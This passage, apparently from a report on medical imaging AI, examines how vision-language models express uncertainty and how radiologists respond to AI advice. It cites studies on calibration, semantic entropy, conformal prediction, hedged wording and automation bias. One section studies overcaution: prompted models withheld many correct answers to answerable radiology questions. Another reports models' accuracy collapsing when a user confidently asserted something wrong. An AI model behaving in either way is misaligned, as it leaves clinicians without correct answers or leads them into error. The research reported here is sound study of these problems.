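Withholding or hedging an answer helps the patient only if the answer was likely to be wrong. Suppose a VLM gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its developers add a filter that withholds 200 of the answers. If 60 of those 200 were wrong, the filter has done no better than withholding answers at random. 30% of the other 800 answers are still wrong, and doctors have lost 140 right answers. If 150 of the 200 were wrong, the error rate among the rest falls to 150 in 800, or 19%, and doctors have lost only 50 right answers.

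Researchers can test a model's caution by comparing the error rate of the answers it withholds with the error rate of those it gives. The same comparison works for hedges. If "possible pneumonia" isn't wrong more often than "pneumonia", the hedge doesn't help a doctor decide which statements to check.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to find doubtful answers is to ask the model how sure it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) compared models from three open families on three sets of questions about medical images and found them overconfident at every size. According to the study's project page, *Hallucination-Aware Calibration*, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65% of the time but had an average confidence of 95%. A version one-sixteenth the size was right 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 86%. The larger model was more accurate but also more confident,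 so the gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 percentage points for both. Asking for the confidence in different ways didn't close the gap.

A hospital can still use an overconfident model's confidence scores to choose which answers to withhold. If the model gives 97% confidence for its right answers and 92% for its wrong ones, the hospital can withhold everything below 95%. A model that gives 65% confidence for every answer and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, but its scores are useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

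Byun recommends adjusting a model's confidence after training to match its accuracy. This corrects the numbers a doctor sees, but simple rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Byun also tests a method that can change the ranking by adding a separate estimate of whether the image supports the answer.

### Semantic entropy

Wienholt and colleagues measured doubt without asking the models for their confidence. They put each question to a model 15 times, with its randomness setting turned up, on the theory that a model that is guessing will give different answers. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and grouped two together if each implied the other, so "right lower lobe pneumonia" and "pneumonia in the right lower lobe" count as one answer. If p is the share of the 15 answers in a group, the discrete semantic entropy is

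−Σ p × log₁₀ p

where the sum runs over all the groups. It is zero if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if all 15 differ. The researchers withheld answers to questions with an entropy above 0.6 in one test and above 0.3 in another.

Suppose the model reads the feverish patient's X-ray and answers "pneumonia" nine times and "atelectasis" six times. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.133 + 0.159, or 0.29. Other mixtures give:

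| 15 answers | Entropy | Limit of 0.6 | Limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pneumonia | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| 9 pneumonia, 6 atelectasis | 0.29 | Answers | Answers |
| 9 pneumonia, 4 atelectasis, 2 effusion | 0.40 | Answers | Withholds |
| 15 different diagnoses | 1.18 | Withholds | Withholds |

Even the stricter limit lets the model answer when it is split 60 to 40 between two diseases that need different treatment. The grouping rule can also overstate the model's doubt when answers differ only in detail. "Right lower lobe pneumonia" implies "pneumonia", but "pneumonia" doesn't imply the lobe, so under a strict reading the two count as different answers even though they don't conflict.

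The study used 706 questions. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public test with equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the viewing plane, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 asked for the diagnosis in images from routine hospital examinations. Before filtering, GPT-4o was right 51.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.8%. The error rates below come from the published results for the two collections. (For GPT-4.1 at the stricter limit, the paper prints an overall accuracy of 63.8%, but its own subtotals give 68.3%.)

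| Model and limit | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Wrong among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 34% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 (89%) | 40% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 (71%) | 32% | 78% |

In every row, the withheld answers were wrong at least twice as often as the others, so the filter passes the test overall. At the stricter limit, however, it withheld more than half of GPT-4o's answers.

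Much of the entropy filter's apparent success in catching wrong answers comes from the mix of questions. Both models usually recognized the type of scan but named the abnormality correctly only about 13% of the time, and the filter withheld most of their answers about abnormalities. A fixed rule could do that without measuring uncertainty. If GPT-4.1 refused every abnormality question in VQA-Med and answered the other 375, it would get 80% right. With the entropy filter, it answered 373 questions and got 76% right.

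On the abnormality questions alone, the filter didn't help GPT-4.1. The model was right on 3 of the 31 questions it answered (10%) and would have been right on 13 of the 94 where the filter withheld its answer (14%). The filter worked better on the hospital images, where 83% of the GPT-4.1 diagnoses it withheld were wrong, compared with 55% of those it let through.

Entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats. In one example, GPT-4o named the same wrong type of scan every time, so its entropy was zero. A model that called every film normal would have zero entropy for every patient.

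The method is fairly quick but not cheap. In a preprint of the study, Wienholt and colleagues report that it takes about 6 seconds and $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, mostly for the 210 comparisons between answers. They consider this affordable for daily use. Both models are now old, but newer ones also gave many wrong answers with high confidence on RadLE 2.0.

### How much work a hospital could hand over

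A hospital might decide what error rate it can accept, then ask how many cases a model could handle alone within that limit. *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) answers this question for five open models, using seven ways of measuring confidence. Three involve questioning the model, for example by asking whether its own answer is true. The other four are probes, small programs that use the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probes only on questions about ordinary photographs, so the medical images were new to them.

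The best probe on radiology questions, BICR, learns by comparing the model's internal activity on the real image with its activity on a blank one. The probe lowers its confidence score if the image made little difference. The table gives BICR's results for all five models together, and the last column shows what a perfect confidence score would achieve.

| Question set | Model accuracy | Handed over at 10% error | Handed over at 20% error | Perfect score at 20% error |
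|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (radiology and anatomy) | 60.9% | 12.1% | 34.6% | 76.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) | 47.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 59.0% |
| PATH-VQA (tissue under a microscope) | 39.5% | 0% | 0% | 49.4% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy. A score that worked perfectly would rank every right answer above every wrong one. The hospital could then accept all the right answers and add wrong ones until they made up 20% of the accepted answers. On SLAKE, where 60.9% of answers were right, it could accept 60.9 / 0.8, or 76.1%, of all answers. BICR reached a little less than half of that.

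Out of 100 SLAKE questions, the models would answer about 35 and get 7 of those wrong. Clinicians would handle the other 65, on which the models would have been wrong about half the time. BICR therefore helps the models choose which questions to leave to clinicians, since 35 answers chosen at random would have included about 14 errors. But one error in every five answers is far too many for diagnoses that nobody reviews, and at one in ten the models could answer only an eighth of the questions. The thresholds also suit these questions, so a hospital would have to set its own on past cases and might not do as well on new ones.

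Here too, some of the gain comes from the easiest questions. On SLAKE, the models named the type of scan correctly 83% of the time. Their 17% error rate was already below a 20% limit, so they could take over all of these questions without a confidence score, but that would save a hospital little. They were right on 43% of the questions about detecting an abnormality, and BICR found no group of these that could safely be handed over to them.

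Confidence was also least informative where the models were weakest. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, BICR gives the right one higher confidence 69% of the time on SLAKE, 63% on GMAI-MMBench and 59% on PATH-VQA, where chance would give 50%. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) warns that errors enter clinical decisions unnoticed when no signal separates a model's confident wrong answers from its right ones.

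Khanmohammadi and colleagues stress how BICR behaves when a model is wrong. When they asked a model whether its answer was true, 41% to 45% of its errors received a confidence above 80%, compared with 1% to 4% under BICR. This difference matters a great deal to a doctor who trusts any answer marked above 80%, but less to a hospital that sets its threshold from past results. Among the tenth of SLAKE answers with the highest confidence, 10.0% were wrong when the confidence came from asking the model and 9.2% when it came from BICR. With a 20% error limit, the hospital would have been able to hand over 29.5% of the cases to the model by asking it, not far below the 34.6% with BICR.

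BICR has a clearer advantage when a model answers without using the image. The researchers selected questions on which the first word of the model's answer stayed the same after they swapped the image for a random one. Only BICR meaningfully lowered its confidence on these questions. Semantic entropy could miss such answers because they may be perfectly consistent.

None of the seven methods was the most reliable at ranking right answers above wrong ones in more than five of the 15 combinations of model and question set. A single language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers as right or wrong, and no radiologist checked its grading on these questions, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

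### Conformal prediction

The methods described so far score each answer and leave the hospital to choose a cutoff. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a cutoff that guarantees a success rate.

Suppose a program estimates the volume of a new patient's brain tumor at 20 to 24 ml. Its developers take 19 earlier patients whose tumors they have measured and record how far each true volume fell outside the program's range. If the 18th smallest of these misses is 3 ml, they widen the new patient's range by 3 ml on each side, to 17 to 27 ml. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, the new patient's miss is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, so the widened range contains the true volume at least 90% of the time.

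The guarantee holds on average over patients, so a program can meet it even if it is always right about easy tumors and usually wrong about difficult ones. It also depends on new patients resembling the old ones. In *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026) tested ranges designed to contain the true volume 90% of the time on 73 patients from other hospitals. For the swelling around the tumor, the standard method's ranges did so in only 78% of patients. The figure rose to 90% after they gave more weight to past patients who resembled the new ones and widened the ranges where the program tended to err.

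For written reports, researchers enlarge a set of candidate reports instead of widening a range. The method guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable report for a chosen share of patients, such as 70%. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested whether this guarantee held when radiologists judged the reports. One model wrote ten reports for each of 97 chest X-ray examinations, and radiologists checked all 970 against the images. They judged only 39% acceptable, meaning that every finding that mattered for the patient was correct.

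The researchers first set up the method without radiologists, as earlier work had done, and counted a report as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 against the reference was at least 0.4. They set the cutoffs on 196 other examinations, then checked the resulting sets against the radiologists' judgments. They tested two versions of each of two methods, SCOPE-Gen and CLM.

| Target | Method | Sets with an acceptable report | Average reports in a set |
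|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 67–68% | 4.7–5.0 |
| 70% | CLM | 75–76% | 9.6–9.9 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 53–54% | 2.0–2.2 |
| 55% | CLM | 67–77% | 8.1–10.0 |

SCOPE-Gen came close to its targets, but a doctor would get about five reports, with a one-in-three chance that none was acceptable and no indication of which one to use. CLM met its targets mostly by returning nearly every report. One version returned all ten reports, but these included an acceptable one for only 77% of the examinations. For the other 23%, the model had written no acceptable report, so no method of choosing among the ten could have reached a target of 80%.

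The guarantee covers whatever the developers define as acceptable. The CheXbert criterion's correlation with the radiologists' judgments was −0.13, which is within the range of chance. GREEN had the highest correlation, at 0.70. SCOPE-Gen's near success depended partly on the cutoff. When the researchers raised the required F1 from 0.4 to 0.5, its sets for the 70% target grew to between six and seven reports. At 0.6, neither method could produce a valid set for that target.

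They also set up the method using the radiologists' judgments directly. One version of SCOPE-Gen then met the 70% target, with 73% on average, but needed 8.6 of the ten reports to do so. The other version failed to produce a valid set in 69 of 100 attempts. These results are rough because they rest on only 77 examinations for setting the cutoff and 20 for testing it. They suggest that a guarantee based on radiologists' judgments would be of little practical use with this model. Conformal prediction can measure how often a model fails, but it can't produce a good report when the model hasn't written one.

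The radiologists also judged the original human reports and found 30 of the 97 unacceptable. A developer who treats those reports as the truth would be guaranteeing agreement with text that is often wrong by the radiologists' standard.

### Matching the wording to the doubt

Most readers of a report see phrases like "probable" or "cannot exclude" and never see a confidence score, so the wording has to convey the model's uncertainty.

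One way to teach a model to tell when it is likely to be wrong is to train it on radiologists' hedges. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) first trained a small vision-language model on phrases such as "may" and "cannot exclude", each linked to the part of the chest X-ray it described. They then trained it on about 2,000 examples in which a hedge in the model's reasoning is followed by a second look at the relevant part of the image. Finally, they rewarded the model when the part it looked at again matched what it wrote next.

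The reports improved on most of the usual metrics, but it is less clear whether the model looked again at the right times. By the researchers' count, 35% of 3,858 test cases needed a second look. The finished model took one in 52% of all cases and in 64% of those that needed it. These figures imply that it also took a second look in about 45% of the cases that didn't need one. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, so the model chose cases better than chance, but not by much. Before the final stage of training, it looked again in 25.5% of all cases and in 25.6% of those that needed it, which is what random choice would produce.

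Chen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists' hedges are a coarse signal of doubt. Radiologists hedge when they find a film hard to read, but a VLM may fail on films that they find easy. The study didn't compare the error rates of the model's hedged and unhedged statements, so it doesn't show whether the model's hedges help a reader.

To make that comparison, researchers need to know how much doubt each phrase expresses. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* estimates this for 42 common phrases. Four language models read pairs of sentences from chest X-ray reports, with the disease blanked out, and chose the one that expressed more certainty. A rating system for competitive games turned these choices into a score μ for each phrase, as it would turn the results of matches into a ranking of players. Two radiologists then judged the lowest phrase, "less likely", to mean a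 17% chance on average and the highest, "most likely", 84%. A curve through those two points converts any score to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

A score of 24.89 means 50%, and a score of 35 means about 71%. Six doctors who compared 50 pairs of phrases agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average. The system rates whole sentences the same way, so it can consider the context as well as the phrase.

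In the 1,473 reports analyzed with this method, radiologists hedged 49% of their mentions of pneumonia and 38% of their mentions of atelectasis, but only 1% of their mentions of pneumothorax. On average, a hedged mention of pneumonia expressed a 42% chance that the patient had it. A model trained on these probabilities could learn that "possible" and "likely" mean different things, which it can't learn from a single label for "uncertain".

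The probabilities describe what the words convey, not how often the disease is present. Wang, Lam and colleagues found a gap between the two, so a model that copied radiologists' language perfectly could also reproduce their errors.

Another approach is to measure the uncertainty separately and give it to the model that writes the report. Alijani and colleagues did this with their ranges for tumor volume. They divided the width of the range by the estimated volume and rated confidence as high when the ratio was below 35%, moderate from 35% to 60%, and low above 60%. In the earlier example, the range of 17 to 27 ml is 10 ml wide and the estimate is 22 ml, so the ratio is 45% and confidence is moderate. They gave GPT-4o the image, the outline of the tumor, the range, and the confidence level, and told it to write more cautiously when confidence was low.

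A radiologist who didn't know which reports came from which prompt rated how well the hedging fitted the width of the range. The average rose from 2.1 out of 5 without the ranges to 4.6 with them, and the rating for factual accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.8. The test covered ten patients and one rater, and GPT-4o had instructions to do what the rater was looking for. The test shows that a language model can express a known amount of doubt in suitable words. When GPT-4o had the same image and outline but no ranges, its hedges fitted poorly, which suggests that estimating the doubt is harder than expressing it.

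### When extra caution removes good answers

Developers often try to make a model more careful by changing its instructions. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested whether this removes correct answers or wrong ones. The 13 language models in the study were given the text of radiology reports, without images. Physicians wrote the 614 questions without seeing the report text, and 154 of them had no answer in the report. A model should quote the answer if the report contains one and otherwise abstain.

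The researchers added an example of a question that the model should decline. The question asks about gallbladder stones, but the report describes a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder has been removed. With this example added, 12 of the 13 models abstained more often on questions that did have an answer. Together they withdrew 272 answers they had previously given to these questions. Three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had overlapped well with the correct text, scoring at least 0.5 out of 1. On average, the withdrawn answers had not been detectably worse than the ones the models kept.

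In return, the models gave 55 fewer answers to questions that the report didn't address, and one model accounted for most of the drop. Overall, the models withheld about 200 largely correct answers along with those 55 and about 70 poor ones. A different example might have worked better, and models that read images may respond differently. But a developer who saw only that the models abstained more often could have mistaken this for better judgment.

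Overall scores can also hide differences in how often models make up answers. When given no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same F1 (0.717 and 0.710), but Claude answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and Llama answered 23%.

Comparing a model with other models was a better way to decide when it should be cautious. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell by 4 percentage points, with no detectable change in F1. But the hospital has to run 13 models instead of one, and the check fails if they all make the same mistake.

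### Disagreement between human readers

Human readers can supply a similar signal. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. Between 2 and 36 people read each image and explained their reasoning aloud, including their doubts. The researchers then trained a model to predict from the image alone whether human readers would disagree with each other, and whether they would disagree with an AI system.

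Such a model could flag a difficult X-ray even if the VLM that drafts the report has high confidence in it. It would also warn radiologists about their own readings, which they may need, given how confident the professionals in the Israeli study were about difficult X-rays that they misread.

Agreement is still an imperfect substitute for being right. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each reading with the original report, which one radiologist wrote and which may be wrong. Accuracy was 29% for readings that referred to the patient's history or other clinical context and 25% for those that didn't. When the researchers compared the two kinds of reading on the same image, the difference shrank to about 1 percentage point, so most of the gap came from the choice of cases. Readers may also all wrongly call an X-ray normal because a nodule is too faint to see, and a system that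 looks for disagreement would then treat the patient as an easy case.

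## How readers respond to confident and hedged answers

A hedge protects the patient only if it changes what the doctor does, as advocates of caution assume. Advocates of commitment assume that the radiologist checking a specific draft will notice when it is wrong, and the draft is safe only if that is true. Researchers have tested this second assumption much more often, and they have found that readers miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch.

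### How often readers accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

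Results for chest X-rays are similar. In a 2022 study, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training, each diagnosed eight films. They looked at each film first and then received simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. They made the right diagnosis 89% of the time with correct advice and 25% of the time with wrong advice. One film showed a pneumothorax. When the advice was "right lower lobe pneumonia", only 15 of 57 physicians gave the right diagnosis, compared with 153 of 158 when the advice named the pneumothorax. Another film showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the advice was "normal", 10 of 48 physicians identified the hernia.

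These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice also helps readers do better than they would alone. An older mammography experiment included a group that worked without software. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of the readers who used it said that cancer was present. Without the software, readers recognized 46% of the same cancers. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that a mammogram was normal, although the software hadn't claimed this.

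The case for commitment depends on m, the probability that a reviewer misses a wrong claim. If m were 75%, as the chest X-ray experiment might suggest, about 35% of reports on patients like the feverish one would go out with the model's wrong diagnosis. The true m is probably lower, since some of those physicians would have made a mistake without any advice. *Source-Dependent Deference* also cites evidence that automation bias grows as advice becomes harder to verify. A radiologist often can't confirm the cause of an opacity on the film, so automation bias is likely to do the most harm in the diagnosis section of a specific draft.

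### Who resists a persuasive wrong answer

A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined which readers accept wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET, a scan that tracks a radioactive substance in the body. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by the vendor RT Medical, adds that each reader worked first alone and then with one of two language models, assigned at random. The readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses and saw the model's reasons for its suggestion.

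GPT-5 received the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o received the same details with the images themselves, and was right 27% of the time. AuntMinnie attributes the higher accuracy to the written descriptions, but the model changed as well, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

The Seoul team reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. For accepting a wrong suggestion, the odds ratio was 0.54 for the reader's expertise, 0.80 for the reader's own confidence and 1.71 for the quality of the model's reasons. Suppose a reader would accept a wrong suggestion half the time. An odds ratio of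 0.54 lowers the odds from 1 to 0.54, and the chance to 0.54 / 1.54, or 35%. The effect on the chance depends on where the reader starts:

| Factor | Odds ratio | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expertise | 0.54 | 12% | 35% | 68% |
| More confidence in one's own diagnosis | 0.80 | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| Better-argued reasons from the model | 1.71 | 30% | 63% | 87% |

An odds ratio refers to one step on a scale, such as one level of expertise, so the table shows which factor matters more only if the steps are comparable.

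Good reasons also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79), so readers are more likely to accept a well-argued answer whether or not it is right. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and gave reasons that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, three of five readers made the wrong diagnosis at first, but all five were right after the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection.

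The largest odds ratio, 3.82, linked the model's confidence to what the researchers call adequate interaction between reader and model. The link was weaker among experts. The researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so the result doesn't establish that confident answers help readers. If a model is more confident when it is right, readers will make better decisions on its confident answers even if they ignore the stated confidence.

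Expertise protects a hospital less than these figures suggest, because the readers who most need advice usually have the least expertise. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* describes a brain MRI study in which less experienced readers gained the most accuracy from a language model's help. Experienced readers wrote better descriptions for the model and so got better suggestions, but gained little from them. A reader's confidence can also make a model less accurate if the reader expresses it in the question. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test in which a confident but misleading statement from the user cut models' average accuracy on image questions from 59.5% to 14.6%.

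### One diagnosis, a list, or a diagnosis with reasons

To learn whether readers do better with narrow or broad answers, researchers have to vary the form of the advice while keeping its accuracy the same. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from CT or MRI images and a short description of the patient, typing each diagnosis as free text.

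| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Agreed when GPT-4 was right | Agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

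The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, agreement means agreeing with the first choice. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Radiologists agreed with a wrong first choice on the list more than twice as often as with a wrong single diagnosis, even though the list is the broadest of the three answers. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of the 20 cases, including three where it was not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases look like a complete set, which discourages readers from considering others.

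They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognize errors. It may help compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw one diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The reasoning group did better than that group because it accepted correct advice more often and because GPT-4 was right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore don't contradict the Seoul finding that good reasons make readers more likely to accept errors.

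Agreement also measures influence imperfectly, since a radiologist may reach the same wrong diagnosis independently. GPT-4 failed on different cases in each format, and its wrong first choices on the lists may have been more plausible.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for the differences in accuracy in two ways, with different results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list, and 1.7 times as high as with the single diagnosis. They also ran a separate analysis of cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% alone. The percentages correspond to eight cases, and they are so high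 that GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of them. They suggest that a list does no harm when its first entry is correct, but provide little evidence about the effect of wrong advice.

Even this experiment didn't test the answers at issue for the feverish patient. A list of five diseases is broad, but each entry is a specific diagnosis, unlike "right lower lobe opacity". None of these experiments gave readers a broad and a specific answer for the same image while holding accuracy fixed, and no other published study appears to have done so. According to the 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, most studies still test algorithms without the radiologists who would use them.

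### Stated confidence and other changes of presentation

In the experiment with 220 physicians, each suggestion came with a random confidence score between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the suggestion was right. The scores had no detectable effect on how confident the physicians were in their own diagnoses or how useful they found the advice. This might mean that readers ignore confidence scores, but the experiment didn't test low scores, such as 30%.

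It also compared two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious part of the film, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. With correct advice, those who saw boxes were right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw examples. With wrong advice, the figures were 24% and 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also followed the advice faster when they saw a box, even when the advice was wrong.

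Boxes worked better than examples for physicians who weren't radiologists only when the stated confidence was high, whereas they helped radiologists only when it was low. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes and picked more typical examples for high-confidence advice, to imitate a real system. Physicians could therefore have been reacting to the boxes and examples themselves rather than to the stated confidence.

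Other experiments have changed the label or the amount of information. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marks on the film changed physicians' confidence by only about 0.1 points on a 7-point scale. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when the researchers labeled the advice as AI instead of human. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice and labeled some of it as AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* found that the type of AI output did not significantly affect radiologists' assessments of lung nodules on CT.

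These experiments varied numbers, pictures, labels and formats, but none compared "pneumonia" with "possible pneumonia". The best evidence that readers act on such wording still comes from reports written by people, such as those in the cyst comparison, where "tumor not excluded" was followed by far more repeat scans than "benign". It isn't clear that a radiologist editing an AI draft would respond the same way. The radiologist might check a hedged claim more carefully, delete the hedge on the assumption that the software adds it routinely, or sign the sentence unchanged.

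### What radiologists do with AI drafts

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant many errors and the readers treat no real patients. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* followed radiologists in a 12-hospital system who used AI drafts in routine work. It compared 11,980 X-rays they reported using the drafts with the same number they had reported earlier without them. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

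The radiologists edited the drafts heavily. They made 31 word changes per 100 words in the median chest X-ray draft, counting additions, deletions and substitutions, and 63 in drafts for other body parts. These figures include rewording, such as changing "heart size normal" to "normal heart size", so they don't show how many clinical errors the radiologists corrected.

To check for remaining errors, radiologists who didn't know which reports had started as drafts reviewed 800 reports, half from each group. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy and no difference in how often the reports contained omissions or extraneous content. The rate of addenda, which correct signed reports, was almost the same, with 16 before drafting began and 17 after.

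The peer review is reassuring, but the addenda are weak evidence. Radiologists added them to only about 0.13% of reports. If 11% of radiologists' reports contain an error, as in the MAIRA-X study, then addenda corrected fewer than one faulty report in 80. The drafts could have led to many more errors without a noticeable change in the number of addenda. The comparison also wasn't randomized.

The hospital system's data also show that a draft can be too definite about a negative finding. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, and the alert system, which relied on the model's drafts, missed nine of them. In eight of those nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the model's draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. Only some radiologists had access to the drafts, so these cases don't show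 whether a radiologist who started from the draft would have overruled it.

If the model is strong, a reviewer doesn't have to catch many errors for its drafts to match human reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, MAIRA-X's reports had errors only slightly more often than radiologists' reports did, so a reviewer could close the gap by fixing about one faulty draft in nine without introducing new errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study outside imaging in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At that rate, 8% to 9% of MAIRA-X's reports would go out with errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, which is some evidence that reviewers can notice what a draft leaves out. With a weak CT model that adds several false findings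 to each report, a reviewer who caught a third of them would still leave far too many.

Some radiologists accept AI drafts more readily than others, and their acceptance can change over time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the same system's suggestions. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a study of 756 chest X-rays in which the share of drafts that five radiologists approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while their time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The article suggests they were coming to trust the system. If the drafts hadn't become more accurate, that trust may have made the radiologists less careful, more efficient, or both.

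AI help can still improve readers' overall performance even when they miss some of its errors. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study of 758 chest X-rays in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved quality scores. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which structured reports prefilled by AI made radiologists more accurate on bedside chest X-rays.

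### Advice can change the reader's own threshold

Readers may also report more findings in general when an AI system reports more. In the lung nodule study, when radiologists changed their list of nodules after seeing the AI output, they added nodules in 23 of 27 cases. When they changed the estimated chance of cancer, they raised it in 24 of 32. A model with a low assertion threshold could therefore lower the threshold of the person checking its output.

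*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* gives enough data to separate this effect from a real improvement in reading. Trainee radiologists read knee scans with and without an AI system. The last two columns show d′, the ability to tell diseased from healthy cases, and c, the threshold for reporting disease, both calculated with the earlier formulas.

| Readers | Sensitivity | Diagnostic specificity | d′ | c |
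|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, alone | 53% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Inexperienced, with AI | 73% | 74% | 1.26 | 0.02 |
| Experienced, alone | 72% | 84% | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Experienced, with AI | 78% | 81% | 1.65 | 0.05 |

The inexperienced trainees became much better at telling abnormal knees from normal ones. The experienced trainees hardly improved at this, but they became more willing to report an abnormality, so they found more real ones and raised more false alarms. The rates pool several conditions, so d′ and c are approximate.

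The trainees also agreed with each other more when they used the system. Agreement between readers who see the same AI advice is a weaker sign that a diagnosis is right, because the advice can lead them to the same mistake.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

If the feverish patient uploads the chest X-ray to a chatbot, they can't tell whether it has located the opacity correctly, let alone whether pneumonia caused it, so they can't catch errors as a radiologist might. The extra detail is also less useful to them. If the patient is mainly deciding whether to seek care, "there is an abnormality in the right lung, see a doctor today" may be almost as useful as the correct diagnosis. The most dangerous error is a false "no acute abnormality", since it gives the patient a reason to stay at home.

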